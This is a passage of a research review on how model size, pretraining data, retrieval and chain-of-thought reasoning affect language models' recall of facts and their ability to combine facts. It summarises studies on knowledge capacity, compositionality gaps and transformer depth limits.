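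The test also has some of this trend built into it. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark had answered them correctly and a larger one had not, so larger models tend to do better on the questions that remain. Li showed that the fit still predicts the size of a model left out of it, but this doesn't remove the selection effect. SimpleQA offers a check, since nobody chose its questions to separate small models from large ones. Its scores also track the logarithm of size closely (R² = 0.90), though developers had published them for only ten of the models.

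To learn a fact, a model seems to need enough mentions of the fact itself, not just of its subject, as the long-tail explanation implies. For well-known Wikidata entries, the models recalled names 73% of the time and founding or opening years 47% of the time. For obscure entries, which they knew much less well, the gap between names and years was only 4 points. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge while only a few say when it opened.

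### Do procedures compress while facts do not?

The most important result in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is that factual scores at a fixed model size have risen far more slowly than the Densing Law predicts. Under this rule of thumb, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. Li tested whether it holds for facts by fitting the scores of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to both size and release date. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), compared with the 1.29 predicted by the Densing Law. The same method gave a gain of about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science.

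Li concludes that, unlike facts, procedures can be compressed. Better designs and training methods can fit more reasoning into the same number of parameters, but a stored fact can't take fewer bits than the information it contains. Facts are still partly compressible, because general patterns can narrow the possibilities. If a model has learned only that a university was probably founded after 1500, it has about 500 likely years to choose from, and specifying the right one still takes about 9 bits, however skilled the model is.

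The evidence for this contrast is good but imperfect. At the top of the interval, a gain of 0.33 points a month, a new model would match the recall of a year-old model 1.8 times its size. The data therefore rule out anything close to the factor of about 11 that the Densing Law implies, but they don't rule out a useful improvement. Newer models may also decline more questions, which would hide some progress because Li's scoring treats declining as not knowing. Since 2023, developers have also added reasoning training, longer pretraining and test-like data, any of which could raise GPQA scores without compression. But longer pretraining should have improved recall too, and recall at a fixed size hardly changed.

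If developers had found ways to improve reasoning in small models but had few ways to make them know more, that would explain part of GPT-4.5's reputation. A very large model would stand out from newer small ones mainly in its knowledge, even if its size had helped both abilities equally.

The paper's results should be treated with caution. It is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its first version attracted attention for estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the analysis and found two serious faults. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code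 and dataset in about four days, that nobody had reviewed them, and that the paper had been premature.

Li's revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers and leaves out 89 questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide for us to learn much about any one model. But Sturb and LawrenceC also tried hard to overturn the finding about time. They allowed for differences between developers and model families and removed the landmark models, and the finding held in every test.

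### Which papers can a model cite?

A second study measured the effects of size and frequency together. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service looked up every reference, and the score combined whether the details were correct with whether the work was relevant. The main analysis used 16 dense models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Average scores rose with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.79), and the best fit to all the models and topics was

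score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.35 for one with 70 billion and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with only 100 works, it gives 0.40 for the largest model. The formula explains 60% of the variation, and model size accounts for more of it than topic frequency does.

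Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by interference rather than a fixed number of storage slots. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space that has far fewer dimensions than there are concepts. The directions therefore overlap, and retrieving one concept also picks up noise from the others. With n dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√n. A model recalls a concept if the concept's signal is stronger than this noise, and the signal grows with the concept's frequency in the training text.

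Suppose that signal is proportional to frequency, and that the k-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to k^−1.23, as the researchers measured for concepts in OpenAlex. The model then recalls every concept up to the rank at which k^−1.23 falls to 1/√n. That rank is proportional to n^0.41, so a model with ten times as many dimensions recalls only about 2.6 times as many concepts. Allen-Zhu and Li's result would suggest ten times as many, but they made sure that every fact appeared often. Both accounts predict that larger models recall rarer facts, but they differ on how quickly this happens as models grow. The data on references can't settle the question because the fitted formula doesn't separate the assumptions.

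Citation counts show the long tail more directly. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, a topic with 32 works. Extending the formula, Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic too. This estimate is so far beyond the data that it mainly illustrates how ineffective it is to add parameters to capture very rare facts.

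The study compared existing models, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences between them. The number of catalogued works is also only a proxy for how often a topic appears in training text. Smith co-founded the company that runs the checking service, though the other four authors compared it with human raters. The service's ratings matched the raters' 94% of the time, and it never marked an invented reference as real.

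### Stored but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one of the best models gives a wrong answer, this usually isn't evidence that it lacks the fact. The discussion so far has assumed that it is. The paper's benchmark, Google's WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

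To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers showed it the roughly 100 words of Wikipedia text leading up to the answer and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known only if the model met the same threshold on four questions asked without the Wikipedia text. Two of these were in the original direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two were in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

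The strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of the facts without thinking, that is, writing a chain of thought before the answer. With thinking, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, and at most about 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems mostly to help models recall facts they have encoded.

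The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from the definitions. A model needs only one success out of two to have encoded a fact but four out of four to know it. If it had an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions, it would know only 75% of the facts. The Wikipedia text may also help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. But the definitions can't explain why the gap is wider for facts from less-viewed pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63.3% in the second.

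Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend less on scaling than on helping models use what they already store. For smaller models, however, their results fit the capacity explanation well. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of unencoded facts from 85% to 23%. Only frontier models appeared to have encoded nearly all the facts tested, and that result depends on which facts the researchers chose.

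### How obscure are the facts?

The two sets of results are compatible because the facts they test differ in rarity. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that WikiProfile covers relatively prominent facts. Even its least-viewed pages are in an encyclopedia that developers are likely to favour in their training data. Li's hardest tiers include researchers whose papers have 10 to 50 citations and the founding years of little-known institutions.

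| Facts | Model | Result without search |
|---|---|---|
| WikiProfile, most-viewed fifth of pages | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% encoded |
| WikiProfile, least-viewed fifth of pages | Gemini 3 Pro | 94.5% encoded |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes, tier 6 | GPT-5 | 43.9% correct |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes, tier 7 | best models | 22–28% correct |

The percentages don't measure the same thing, because Li's models received no helpful passage and Li defined the top tiers by what other models got wrong. Still, they show that a model can encode nearly all the facts in one test and answer very few of the questions in another.

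Capacity figures also suggest that a frontier model should have room for Wikipedia. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right that it contains well under 14 billion bits of knowledge, a model with several hundred billion parameters could hold it many times over. Smaller models, however, learn surprisingly less than their theoretical capacity would allow. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest Gemma 3 model has room for 54 billion bits, but it failed to encode nearly a quarter of the WikiProfile facts. Too few exposures, too much junk data and the need to store other information probably all contribute.

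A wrong answer to one of Li's questions doesn't directly show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it, but comparing models with and without thinking gives indirect evidence. Across 30 such pairs, thinking raised scores by 2.3 points on average, though the effect varied widely because some models declined more questions when thinking. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. If thinking mainly helps models recall stored facts, these results suggest that models store most of the moderately obscure facts but sometimes fail to recall them, and that they don't store most of the rarest ones. A larger pretraining run would then help most with the rarest facts, and better training in recall would help with the rest.

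### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Surprisingly, a chain of thought can help a model answer questions that need no reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so the parameters were the same in both cases. The researchers used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simpler questions built from templates, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce a correct answer at least once, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. In one case, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions a model could answer. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning gained no more than the others, so the benefit probably didn't come from breaking questions into parts.

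The researchers identified two causes, one of which is additional computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so the extra tokens themselves helped somewhat. But the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched that of real reasoning.

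The other cause is that related facts help a model recall the one it needs. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. But false facts can mislead the model, since chains of thought that contained one were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

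In these results, reasoning helped models recall facts they had stored in pretraining, so the SimpleQA score of a model that answers immediately understates what it knows. The weakest of the three models gained the most from reasoning and the strongest gained the least, so a better model may need less help to recall what it knows. GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o on SimpleQA could therefore come partly from easier recall as well as from knowing more facts.

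### Memorising or looking up

Developers can also leave facts outside the parameters and let the model look them up. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied the trade-off between storing facts in parameters and looking them up by training models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. For each question, a search system supplied the five most relevant passages from a separate store of text. The researchers varied model size, the amount of pretraining and the size of the store, and tested the models on nine benchmarks, including SimpleQA.

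A retrieval store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for small models with little pretraining. On most of the multiple-choice tests, however, accuracy rose more for larger models with more pretraining, so retrieval doesn't simply replace what a small model lacks. The larger models may have been better at using a passage to rule out the wrong options.

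Singh and colleagues also filled the store with text that the models had already seen in pretraining, which preserved 72–92% of the gain from new text. Small models may never have stored the facts in that text, so the result doesn't show that they had stored them but failed to recall them. Either way, storing rare facts in the parameters matters most when the model must answer from memory or needs a fact to work out what to look up.

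## Do larger models get better at combining facts they know?

A model can recall every fact a question requires and still get the answer wrong, because it also has to combine the facts. Early studies found that larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. A broader test in 2025 found that models did improve substantially with size, but only up to about 70 billion parameters. Reasoning training and writing out steps made about as much difference between two OpenAI models as a 400-fold increase in size did elsewhere. Experiments with small models suggest that the training text can matter more than size, because a model may be unable to combine a fact with others if it has only seen that fact on its own.

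### Separating combination from knowledge

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, give the example of completing the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop leads from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second from Wonder to his mother, Lula. Researchers call Wonder the bridge entity because he connects the two facts, although the sentence never names him.

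A model's overall score on questions that require combining two facts depends on both its knowledge and its reasoning. Suppose a model knows each fact with probability p and correctly combines two facts it knows with probability c. If these chances are independent and the model never guesses, its score is p²c. If a larger pretraining run raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves c at 0.4, the score more than triples, from 10% to 32%, even though the model is no better at combining facts.

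To isolate c, researchers ask each component question separately and keep only the multi-hop questions for which the model got every component right. The compositionality gap is the share of those questions that the model still gets wrong:

gap = (components all right, final answer wrong) / (components all right)

In the example, the gap is 1 − c, or 60%, both before and after the larger run.

A model can pass even this test by recall rather than reasoning. For example, it might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It should work out the answer, the United States, from her birth year, 1984. But Johansson is American, so the model could answer correctly merely because her name often appears near "United States" in its training text. Checking that the model knows her birth year and the host of the 1984 Games doesn't rule out this shortcut.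 The training text may also state a combined fact outright, as when an article about Wonder's mother mentions that her son recorded "Superstition". Larger models store more facts, probably including more combined ones, so a gap that shrinks with size may partly reflect better recall.

Performance also depends on whether the model can write out its steps. Once it has written "The singer is Stevie Wonder", naming his mother is an ordinary recall question. A model that must answer immediately has to make both hops within a limited number of layers.

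### What changed as models grew

According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Press and colleagues found in 2022 that larger GPT-3 models improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones, and that the compositionality gap didn't shrink. These results cover one family of models and one kind of question, which is too little to support the survey's conclusion that the ability to reason doesn't depend on a model's size.

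Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts like the one about "Superstition". For the first hop, they measured how strongly a model's internal state pointed to Stevie Wonder after it read "the singer of 'Superstition'", and compared this with a prompt about a different singer's song. At the best layer, the matching prompt gave the stronger signal in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest. Chance would give 50%.

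For the second hop, Yang and colleagues pushed the internal state slightly further towards Wonder. This made the model's completion more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model was better at identifying the singer but no better at using him to find the mother. They suggest that this is why the gap did not shrink in GPT-3.

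The measurements are indirect, though, and don't show whether the model's answer was right. Each intervention also changed only one layer, so it could miss a hop that the model spreads over several layers. The results depended heavily on the type of question. When the prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for the president, the second hop showed up in more than 80% of cases at every model size.

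Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap itself in newer models. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and answers, followed by a new input. They compared model sizes on four tasks, with 100 questions each:

- translating a word's antonym into Spanish
- adding 100 to a number and doubling the result
- naming the capital of the country where a park is
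- giving the birth year of a book's author

The ordinary models answered immediately, while the reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first. The last column of the table gives the change in the log-odds of combining the facts correctly, the same scale used earlier for GPT-4.5's benchmark gains.

| Models compared | Main difference | Gap | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
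| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | size | 72% → 39% | +1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | size | 74% → 49% | +1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning training and written steps | 41% → 31% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | reasoning training and written steps | 49% → 18% | +1.48 |

Size clearly helped in both families, which contradicts the simple claim that only knowledge grows with scale. But each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap didn't shrink between Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model and an instruction-tuned version of the 405-billion one. With at most 400 questions per model, the test could easily have missed an improvement of a few points.

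The two comparisons with reasoning models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so the difference between their gaps probably comes from reasoning training and written steps. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o and o4-mini differ, and Khandelwal and Pavlick are reluctant to say what caused the much larger improvement between those two models.

The comparison between sizes could understate how much larger models improve, because each model's gap covers only the questions whose components that model answered correctly. A large model's set therefore includes more obscure parks and books, which may be harder to combine. Shortcuts could instead exaggerate the improvement.

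Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs that a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters may take shortcuts when combining facts. When it correctly translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym appeared in its internal state before the translation did. But when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director appeared before the year. The model may have learned a direct association between the film and the year, or it may have represented the director in a form that the researchers' method can't detect.

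Some newer models are quite good at answering multi-hop questions immediately. In a January 2026 blog post, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported results on a new set of questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A shortcut is unlikely because hardly any text would connect Tesla with radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from scale.

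The scores show how errors build up over a chain. A two-hop question has one link between facts, and a three-hop question has two. If each link independently had the same chance of success, the three-hop score would be the square of the two-hop score, or 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 10% for Opus 4. The actual scores are only slightly lower. A modest improvement in each link could therefore greatly improve accuracy on long chains.

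### Unreliable recall and written steps

A model that answers a component question correctly may get it wrong when the wording changes. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore used a stricter test in *Composition Collapse*, which covered six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 390 questions that combined the dates of historical events, for example asking which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta. They counted a question only if the model had answered correctly about each fact in several wordings and had also got every component question right on its own.

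The stricter test removed 15–44% of the questions that the usual test would have counted, depending on the model, and lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Part of the ordinary compositionality gap therefore comes from unreliable recall. This matters when comparing model sizes, because larger models probably recall facts more reliably. But the correction is small compared with the 33-point fall in Llama 3's gap, unless it is much larger for a 1-billion-parameter model.

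Many failures remained even when recall was reliable. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of questions that combined two facts, 70% of those with four and 81% of those with eight. Three models of about the same size, which gave consistent answers about single facts 88–90% of the time, failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions. These questions asked about the order of two events, so the worst model did little better than guessing. Each model's result is based on at most 25 questions, but such a large difference between the models suggests that post-training can strongly affect how well a model combines facts without changing how many it knows.

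All these models could write one to four sentences of reasoning before answering. Yu and colleagues then let one of them, Qwen3-8B, reason for up to 16,000 tokens. It corrected 70–75% of its failures (13 of 18 on questions with four facts, 7 of 10 with six and 3 of 4 with eight). Because the original test already allowed brief reasoning, this result doesn't show how much written steps help a model that would otherwise answer immediately.

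The benefit also depended on the task. With long reasoning, the model failed 4% of the questions that asked it to put events in order, but still failed 53% of those that asked which events came before or after a given one. The researchers reviewed 251 failures across all the models and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting problems rather than to reasoning.

Reinforcement learning on similar questions also helped, mainly on questions with the same number of facts as those in training. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two-fact and four-fact questions cut its failure rate on four-fact questions from 70% to 25%, but on eight-fact questions only from 81% to 74%. A longer round of training that included eight-fact questions cut the eight-fact failure rate to 36%, so the model already had enough parameters to answer more of these questions than it did before training.

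### Facts seen only on their own

Pretraining may similarly determine which facts a model can combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which rules out shortcuts from pretraining. Without writing out steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So they could evidently combine facts internally, and something about how they had learned the real facts seems to have made those easier to use.

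One possibility is that the pretraining text had already combined the real facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this by pretraining small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text included sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, while for the other group it gave each fact only separately. The models then had to answer questions immediately.

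When the training text contained no combined sentences, the models got nearly all single-hop questions right but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding combined sentences raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 76% for people in the first group, but accuracy for the second group stayed at 1–2% in all nine versions of the experiment.

Sentences that gave the birthday without naming the friend were effective, but sentences that also named the friend left accuracy at 2% when used alone. Like the effective sentences, the test questions didn't name the friend, so the models seem to have needed practice with that form.

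When the training data had no sentences combining facts about the people in the test, making the model larger did not help. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues argue that no number of parameters can make up for this missing exposure, but their experiment can't establish that, because the largest model was only about a ninetieth of the size at which Llama 3's gap stopped shrinking. They acknowledge that ordinary text often mentions related facts together, which might provide enough exposure without specially written sentences.

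Even the 76% may reflect recall rather than reasoning, because the pretraining text contained combined facts about those same people. The researchers suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

### Why both facts may not be enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for such failures. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts made of abstract symbols. Every fact appeared on its own, and some also appeared in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions directly, but only if the fact needed for the second hop had appeared in a two-hop example, while the fact for the first hop could have appeared only on its own.

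To identify the mother of the singer of "Superstition", such a model would need training on another two-hop example that uses the fact about Wonder's mother, perhaps one about a different song of his. It could then apply that fact to "Superstition", even if its training data stated who sings the song only as a separate fact.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to which layers of the model look facts up. When a prompt names Stevie Wonder, the lower layers can retrieve his mother's name immediately, and the upper layers only have to output it. Training on that fact by itself therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up. When the prompt mentions only the song, the lower layers have to identify Wonder first, and by then the model has passed the layers that could have retrieved his mother's name.

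*Hopping Too Late* (2024) found evidence of the same problem in ordinary pretrained models, where the early layers identify the bridge entity. It tested Llama and Pythia models with up to 70 billion parameters. According to Venuto and Venuto's *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the same work also found that copying the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of failed answers. Passing the bridge entity through the earlier layers again presumably gave the model another chance to look up the second fact. Zhang and colleagues similarly ran the same four layers of their small model twice, which greatly improved its answers to the questions it had been failing.

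Venuto and Venuto solved the problem in a similar small model by changing only its training data. They repeated each separate fact with a meaningless token in front of it, which moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second hop of a question. The model's accuracy at combining facts it had never seen in a two-hop example then rose from near zero to almost perfect.

The remedy worked only if the training data still included two-hop examples with other facts and those other facts also appeared in the new format. The model had the same eight layers throughout, so neither its size nor its design can explain why it failed at first. Still, the main experiments used only 200 entities and 20 kinds of relation, and Venuto and Venuto don't claim that their format would work with natural language.

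### When size does help

Larger models do seem to get better at combining facts when the training text combines facts often enough. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained tiny transformers on facts about invented things and on 90% of the two-hop combinations of those facts. They then tested the models on the remaining 10%, requiring them to answer immediately. Accuracy improved consistently with width and with depth, and wider models also learned sooner.

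This result is compatible with the failures that Karmim and colleagues found. By default, the two-hop questions covered ten things, each directly related to all the others, so every fact could serve as the second hop in at least eight combinations. Only a tenth of the combinations were held back, so the models had almost certainly been trained on combinations that used every fact the test required. Greater size may therefore help a model combine facts in new ways when it has already seen them used in other combinations, but not when it has only seen them separately.

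Other kinds of reasoning may scale differently. Minegishi and colleagues also tested analogies, in which the model had to match things in one group with their counterparts in another. Models with a width of 64 almost never succeeded. Those with a width of 128 or 256 were the most likely to succeed, but the task became harder to learn at a width of 512.

A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series in which Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge capacity, tested larger models with every fact supplied in the prompt, so the task required no factual recall. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 16 of them transformers, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, stated that three others were born in the same year as one of them, and ended with a question that required connecting the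 two kinds of statement. Guessing would score 33%.

Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did noticeably better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, the standard transformer's score on MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exams, rose from 44.5% to 60.6%. Corrected for guessing, that is a rise from 26% to 47%, while the two-hop score rose from about zero to 25%. The two gains are similar in size, but the 3-billion-parameter model had already made about half of the MMLU gain, while the two-hop gain appeared only in the largest models and was much more fragile.

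Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning starting early in pretraining, instead of leaving them for later training. If that works, how much a larger run improves a model's ability to combine facts will depend on what its developers add to the training text as well as on the model's size.

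## Why might extra pretraining add few reasoning steps?

Extra pretraining might add few reasoning steps even if the training text contained flawless reasoning. One possible reason is that the number of layers limits a model's serial depth, which is how many computations it can perform in sequence before it outputs a token, and this limit grows very slowly with compute. Another is that few tokens in ordinary text depend on reasoning, so predicting them better hardly lowers the loss. There is some evidence for both explanations, but models, including GPT-4.5, can get around the limit on layers by writing out their steps.

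### How slowly depth grows

Under the scaling rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, the best number of parameters, N, grows roughly with the square root of compute, or about 3.2-fold for ten times the compute. N is also roughly proportional to L × w², where L is the number of layers and w is the width. If developers keep the network's shape fixed, w grows in proportion to L, which makes N proportional to L³. With C for compute, this gives

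L ∝ N^(1/3) ∝ C^(1/6)

With ten times the compute, a model therefore has only about 1.5 times as many layers. An 80-layer model would grow to about 117 layers, and doubling the number of layers would take 64 times the compute.

Meta's Llama 3 models follow this rule fairly well. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the version with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and the one with 405 billion has 126. The rule predicts 144 for the larger model, but Meta put more of the extra parameters into width. The 405-billion version has 51 times as many parameters as the 8-billion version and 3.9 times as many layers (126 versus 32), compared with a predicted 3.7 times. One practical reason not to build much deeper networks is that chips can share the work within a layer but have to run the layers in turn. Hoffmann and colleagues made their own models slightly shallower than earlier research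 recommended because this ran faster on their hardware.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers in GPT-4.5. If its active parameters only doubled from GPT-4, as outsiders guess, and it kept the same ratio of width to depth, it would have about 1.3 times as many layers. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model doesn't add layers.

A model gains depth much faster by writing tokens before it answers. Each token is fed back in for another pass through all the layers, so an 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can perform up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. By the rule above, a thousandfold increase in layers would take 10¹⁸ times the compute. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of writing, because many tokens only supply wording. The top layer's results also reach the bottom of the next pass only through the chosen token, and a token from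 Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits.

The layer count is a crude measure because each layer contains many operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) instead measures the longest series of dependent operations a model can perform without passing through readable text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts this at no more than 21,235 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B with 256,000 tokens of text. The true figure could be much lower, since the exact minimum is very hard to compute, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains. Most of these operations are also just parts of sums within a layer and don't resemble reasoning steps. Still, design can change the limit greatly. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that refines a draft over many rounds, it is about 29 times as high if nobody can read what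 passes between the rounds. No plausible increase in compute would deepen an ordinary transformer that much.

### What theory proves about a single pass

Some long calculations need little depth. To add 1,000 numbers, a network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Other problems seem to need more and more rounds as the input grows, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't perform enough rounds in one pass.

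Theorists make this precise by treating one pass as a circuit of fixed depth. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which such circuits can solve with a reasonable number of components. If widely believed but unproven conjectures hold, this rules out following an arbitrarily long list of instructions to find the final state of a simple machine. It also rules out deciding whether one-way roads lead from one town to another on a map of any size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add:

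- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the simple machine.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

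Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved something similar for school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Again assuming an unproven conjecture, they showed that for any fixed number of layers, there is an input length at which no model of reasonable width can always give the answer directly. But a model with five layers and a fixed width can solve arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes out each simplification. In their experiments, small transformers trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also handled longer inputs than they had seen in training.

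These worst-case results show that a model must fail on some inputs once the inputs are long enough. They give no reason to expect failure on short or typical problems. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt would have to be before a related theorem, which doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, applied to a 28-layer model. Writing down the number of tokens would take more than 10³⁴ digits. The theory's positive results are also limited, because they prove that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them.

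### How many steps fit into one pass?

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers average accuracy instead of the worst case. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. It proves that if you replace a model's finished chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on that chain, such as filler, the model can't score above the ceiling, however it was trained. It also proves that no fixed-depth computation can closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. However, a single pass can read the answer from the finished chain. All the serial computation needed to beat the ceiling therefore happens while the model writes the chain.

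One of their tasks gives an object in one of 60 orientations and asks for its orientation after a series of rotations. For long series, the ceiling is barely above guessing, which scores 1.7%. He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and showed them the correct orientation after every rotation. In one pass, a two-layer model could track about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Models that instead wrote down each orientation solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

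Doubling the layers thus multiplied the number of steps by nearly four. If that pattern held for larger models, using ten times the compute, which adds about 50% more layers, would roughly double the steps that fit into one pass. That gain is proportionally larger than the increase in layers, but still very small compared with what a long chain of thought adds.

Depth doesn't seem to limit real models on short versions of this task. He and colleagues described the rotations in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters). Without a chain of thought, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations, whereas a two-layer network trained on the task had managed eight. The Qwen3 models did equally badly on two easier versions that a fixed-depth circuit can in theory solve completely, so they had evidently not learned to use their layers for this. The worded version is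 also harder to read, since the prompt has to list the effect of every rotation on every orientation. Even with its full chain of thought, the largest model got only 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight.

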